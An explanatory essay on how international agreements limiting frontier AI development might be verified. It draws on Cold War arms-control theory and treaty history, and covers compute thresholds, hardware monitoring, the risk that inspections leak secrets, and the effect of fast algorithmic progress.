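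Under European law, a company does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for a model if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. The European Commission allows the licence to prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate. Such a term gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but would do little to deter a foreign intelligence agency.

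The best time to apply a type rule to open weights is therefore before release, with testers assuming that users will add tools and remove safeguards. For models already public, inspectors would have to rely on the hardware. A whitelist at registered data centres would stop an operator from openly running a banned model on thousands of chips, but it would not cover smaller sites. Under the draft agreement, the largest unregistered cluster could have nearly twice the memory needed to hold DeepSeek-R1's weights.

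## Where computing differs from missiles

Most of the methods proposed so far for verifying AI agreements have a counterpart in a Cold War treaty. Some scholars think the resemblance is misleading. They argue that a government can hide banned computing among permitted computing far more easily than it could hide a missile field, and that inspectors who looked closely enough to find it would also learn a great deal of other information. Others reply that the most dangerous AI work still needs thousands of chips, which few companies can make and which use too much power to hide easily.

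### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted foreign inspections because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state could always prove its compliance by allowing such inspections, so Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals seldom limit their weapons, is incomplete.

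In their model, one state might secretly arm, and the other offers it a better settlement for not doing so. If we ignore a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal when:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and d is the chance that the other party detects an attempt that fails. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, because the other party withdraws its reward if it detects the attempt or the weapon appears.

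Suppose p is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. The right side is then 4, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one third. If the weapon is worth 80 instead of 50, the right side is 7 and the chance of detection has to be at least two thirds.

The monitored state also needs an upper limit on d. A higher chance of detection requires more access, and at some point the other side would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the monitored state can safely allow only a one-half chance of detection, the two states can agree to ban the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 80.

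Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is encouraging for AI because several proposed systems would let only hashes or test results leave the building. But two of the model's assumptions fit missiles better than computing. The model assumes there are no false alarms, whereas rerunning honest AI work sometimes produces results that don't match the original. It also assumes that a state can't arm much before its rival can react, whereas a large training run can take less than three weeks.

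Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without that access, American intelligence agencies still presumed the programmes existed, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit their largest warships, whose construction spies could watch.

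### What makes a technology hard to limit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They looked at how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how far armed forces and the wider economy have integrated it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

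Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapons technologies, including these:

| Technology | Uses easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits on silos, checked by satellite |
| Nuclear fuel production | No | No | Non-proliferation treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles | Yes | Yes, at least by armies | Limits with restricted inspections |
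| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | Ban with no inspection system |

Rockets became easier to limit over time. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet space programme and military still used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States could then drop its demand for inspections.

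Satellites became harder to limit after the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections of satellites. Three later rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck one.

Biotechnology is the discouraging comparison for AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although Daley notes that ordinary political disputes, such as those over export controls, also contributed to this.

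Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to control as biotechnology, because its military purpose is hidden in software and both armies and businesses will use it widely. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, though states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage. Their forecast concerns military AI systems and goes beyond their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors and contain no case resembling a limit on AI chips.

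Daley places large computing clusters between silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can find the building, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A cap on the number of chips would therefore be fairly easy to verify, while a ban on one use of them would be much harder. The history of rockets also suggests that governments could make AI easier to limit by using different equipment for permitted and banned work, such as chips built for a single model.

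*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies both theories and concludes that states probably won't control AI in general, but that limits on developing superintelligence are promising. One reason is that a state could keep its largest training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors at the training site would see less of the military's work. But the military computers could probably train models too, so the inspectors would still want to visit them.

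### Better monitoring and better spying

Vaynman (2021) pointed out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that new monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because it can also help a state collect information it was never meant to have. Daley applies this argument to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance.

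A monitor checking the declarations might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data crosses the network. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a company's experiments, particularly when combined with satellite images and hiring data.

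The owner also has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from stored data. This complicates compute accounting, because better software for searching old records would detect more cheating but could also extract more secrets.

Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying provides less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and how much doubt to accept was a matter of judgment. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

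Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says recent work on "minimal disclosure" has demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. That work is useful, but it does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. No such system can control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

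*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a physical method that uses a neutron beam to compare a warhead with an authenticated "golden copy." A mask whose composition the inspectors don't know scrambles the measurements, so they can tell whether the two objects match but cannot work out the design. In computing, the hash of an approved model file is a fair equivalent of a golden copy, but a training run has no golden copy because each run differs from the last.

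*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside a protected part of a processor to answer questions that need some judgement. The auditor reads the owner's files and issues signed findings, and a cap on the number of questions limits how much the other side can learn. If every answer were yes or no, 100 questions could reveal at most 100 bits, compared with more than 5 trillion bits in DeepSeek-R1's weights. But 100 bits would be enough to reveal the date of a planned training run. If the auditor is a leading commercial model, the owner also has to trust the company that runs it.

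An article on the legal and security site Lawfare is more optimistic, arguing that such techniques would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. This would be much better than sending people to inspect sensitive equipment, and on Coe and Vaynman's theory it would remove the main obstacle to an agreement. The argument depends on hardware that a determined state cannot break into, and no one has yet demonstrated such hardware.

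Nuclear safeguards have a better record of protecting confidential information than the theory might suggest. Baker quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as reporting no substantiated case of improper disclosure since it began handling large amounts of inspection data in 1970. This is the agency's own account, and a spy would try to leave no evidence. But governments with valuable nuclear industries have kept admitting its inspectors for decades.

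### Is AI something a treaty can count?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the comparison with arms control altogether, calling it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI. One model can produce a legal brief, a phishing campaign and part of a protein design on the same day without any change to an inspector's inventory. They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their article from a conversation with one of them.

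They also argue that American courts would enforce the limits on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own people ignored the limits. Because China is behind in advanced chips and models, they say, a slowdown for everyone would help it catch up. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China the inputs to AI, such as chips, manufacturing tools and cloud services.

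Others have objected that nobody can test an AI system the way inspectors tested missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty with today's methods for studying a model's inner workings, which do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

These objections are strong against a treaty on what people may do with AI, but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, because enforcing that limit would not require judging whether an answer was a legal brief or a phishing email. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre accept that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and compare banning it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But those states agreed to limit particular products of industry, such as poison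 gas and exploding bullets. Lamberth and Scharre list restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify limits on military AI.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on the hardware being concentrated and traceable. To deny China "the chips already in the wild", as they propose, the United States would need to know where those chips were and who was using them, which is much of what a treaty inspector would want to know. Their policy has the advantage of not needing China's consent, but they acknowledge that current controls leak, and cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

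Supporters of limits shouldn't overstate how easily outsiders can detect the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure for detectable sites, 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that outsiders can detect a site of that size, but not how small a site they could detect. Their study also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

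*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of known sites as possible today and as the method with the strongest precedent. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would include destroying sample chips to examine them, and the paper cites researchers who consider such audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

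### What past treaties suggest

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, came out of a two-day event in April 2026 where researchers, students and arms control professionals worked with Uppsala University's data on past treaties. It found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The paper focuses on autonomous weapons more than computing, but any AI treaty would face the same political climate.

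In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using features such as how much inspectors could see and whether a state could refuse a visit. START scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than the others on average, with many exceptions.

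Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict the low score for biological weapons, but Wan, Miars and colleagues put more weight on politics. The highest-scoring treaties were mostly between Washington and Moscow, which could each demand as much as they conceded. The scores also depend on weights the team chose, and they measure the verification a treaty provided for, not how well that verification worked. The INF Treaty, for example, scored well but collapsed in a dispute over one missile.

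Who inspects depends partly on how many parties a treaty has. In Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other. In treaties with more members, 47 per cent relied on an international body. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that such bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. They propose a new organisation for AI that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. An anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful friend.

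Andersson Sundén and colleagues think staffing would be harder than in earlier treaties. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also argue that AI is more deeply dual-use than chemical weapons, since a chip cluster has many civilian uses and sarin has none. This slightly overstates the difference, because some of sarin's ingredients have civilian uses, and chemical inspectors already have to deal with them.

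Researchers from China, the United States and other countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They discuss how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims" and describe three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections, zero-knowledge proofs and monitoring equipment in data centres, respectively, seem to be natural examples.

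Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and they call for research that both countries can trust. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. Daley credits it with developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Years for silos, minutes for software

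Arms control treaties could be slow because the weapons changed slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work, but estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Developing a new missile type | 10 years |
| Negotiating SALT II | More than 6 years |
| Reopening Trident missile tubes | Several months, perhaps years |
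| A cycle of change in AI capabilities | 6 to 24 months |
| Training a 100-billion-weight model on 10,000 H100s | 17 days |
| Switching a prepared cluster from inference to training | Minutes |

Inspectors could be fairly sure that a silo field would change little between morning and evening, but they couldn't assume the same of a data centre unless they left monitoring equipment running. Daley adds that a system which detects a banned run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. The checks would therefore have to work during training.

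Better algorithms create a different problem, because they let the same amount of computation achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that rate continued, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval under their draft, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. Over six years, the time it took to negotiate SALT II, the same computation would become 3⁶, or 729, times as effective.

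The Soviet Union could add warheads without building more silos. Replacing an SS-11 with an SS-19 gave a silo six warheads instead of one. If algorithms improved threefold each year, AI developers would get a sixfold gain from the same chips in about 20 months. The Soviet Union also had to test the SS-19 in the open, while an AI company can test a better algorithm indoors.

The threefold estimate describes past progress. Future progress might be slower, particularly if an agreement restricted research, or faster if AI systems took over more of that research. Negotiators could allow for progress by lowering the threshold each year, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. If a limit of 10²⁴ operations were cut to a third each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in a little over three weeks.

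The alternative is to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing, because progress in one can offset limits on another. But it concedes that AI research seems harder to detect than the activities earlier treaties covered, since it needs relatively few chips and little else visible from outside. Inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. They could also read the scientific literature for signs of banned work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, though that would mainly catch researchers who weren't trying to hide.
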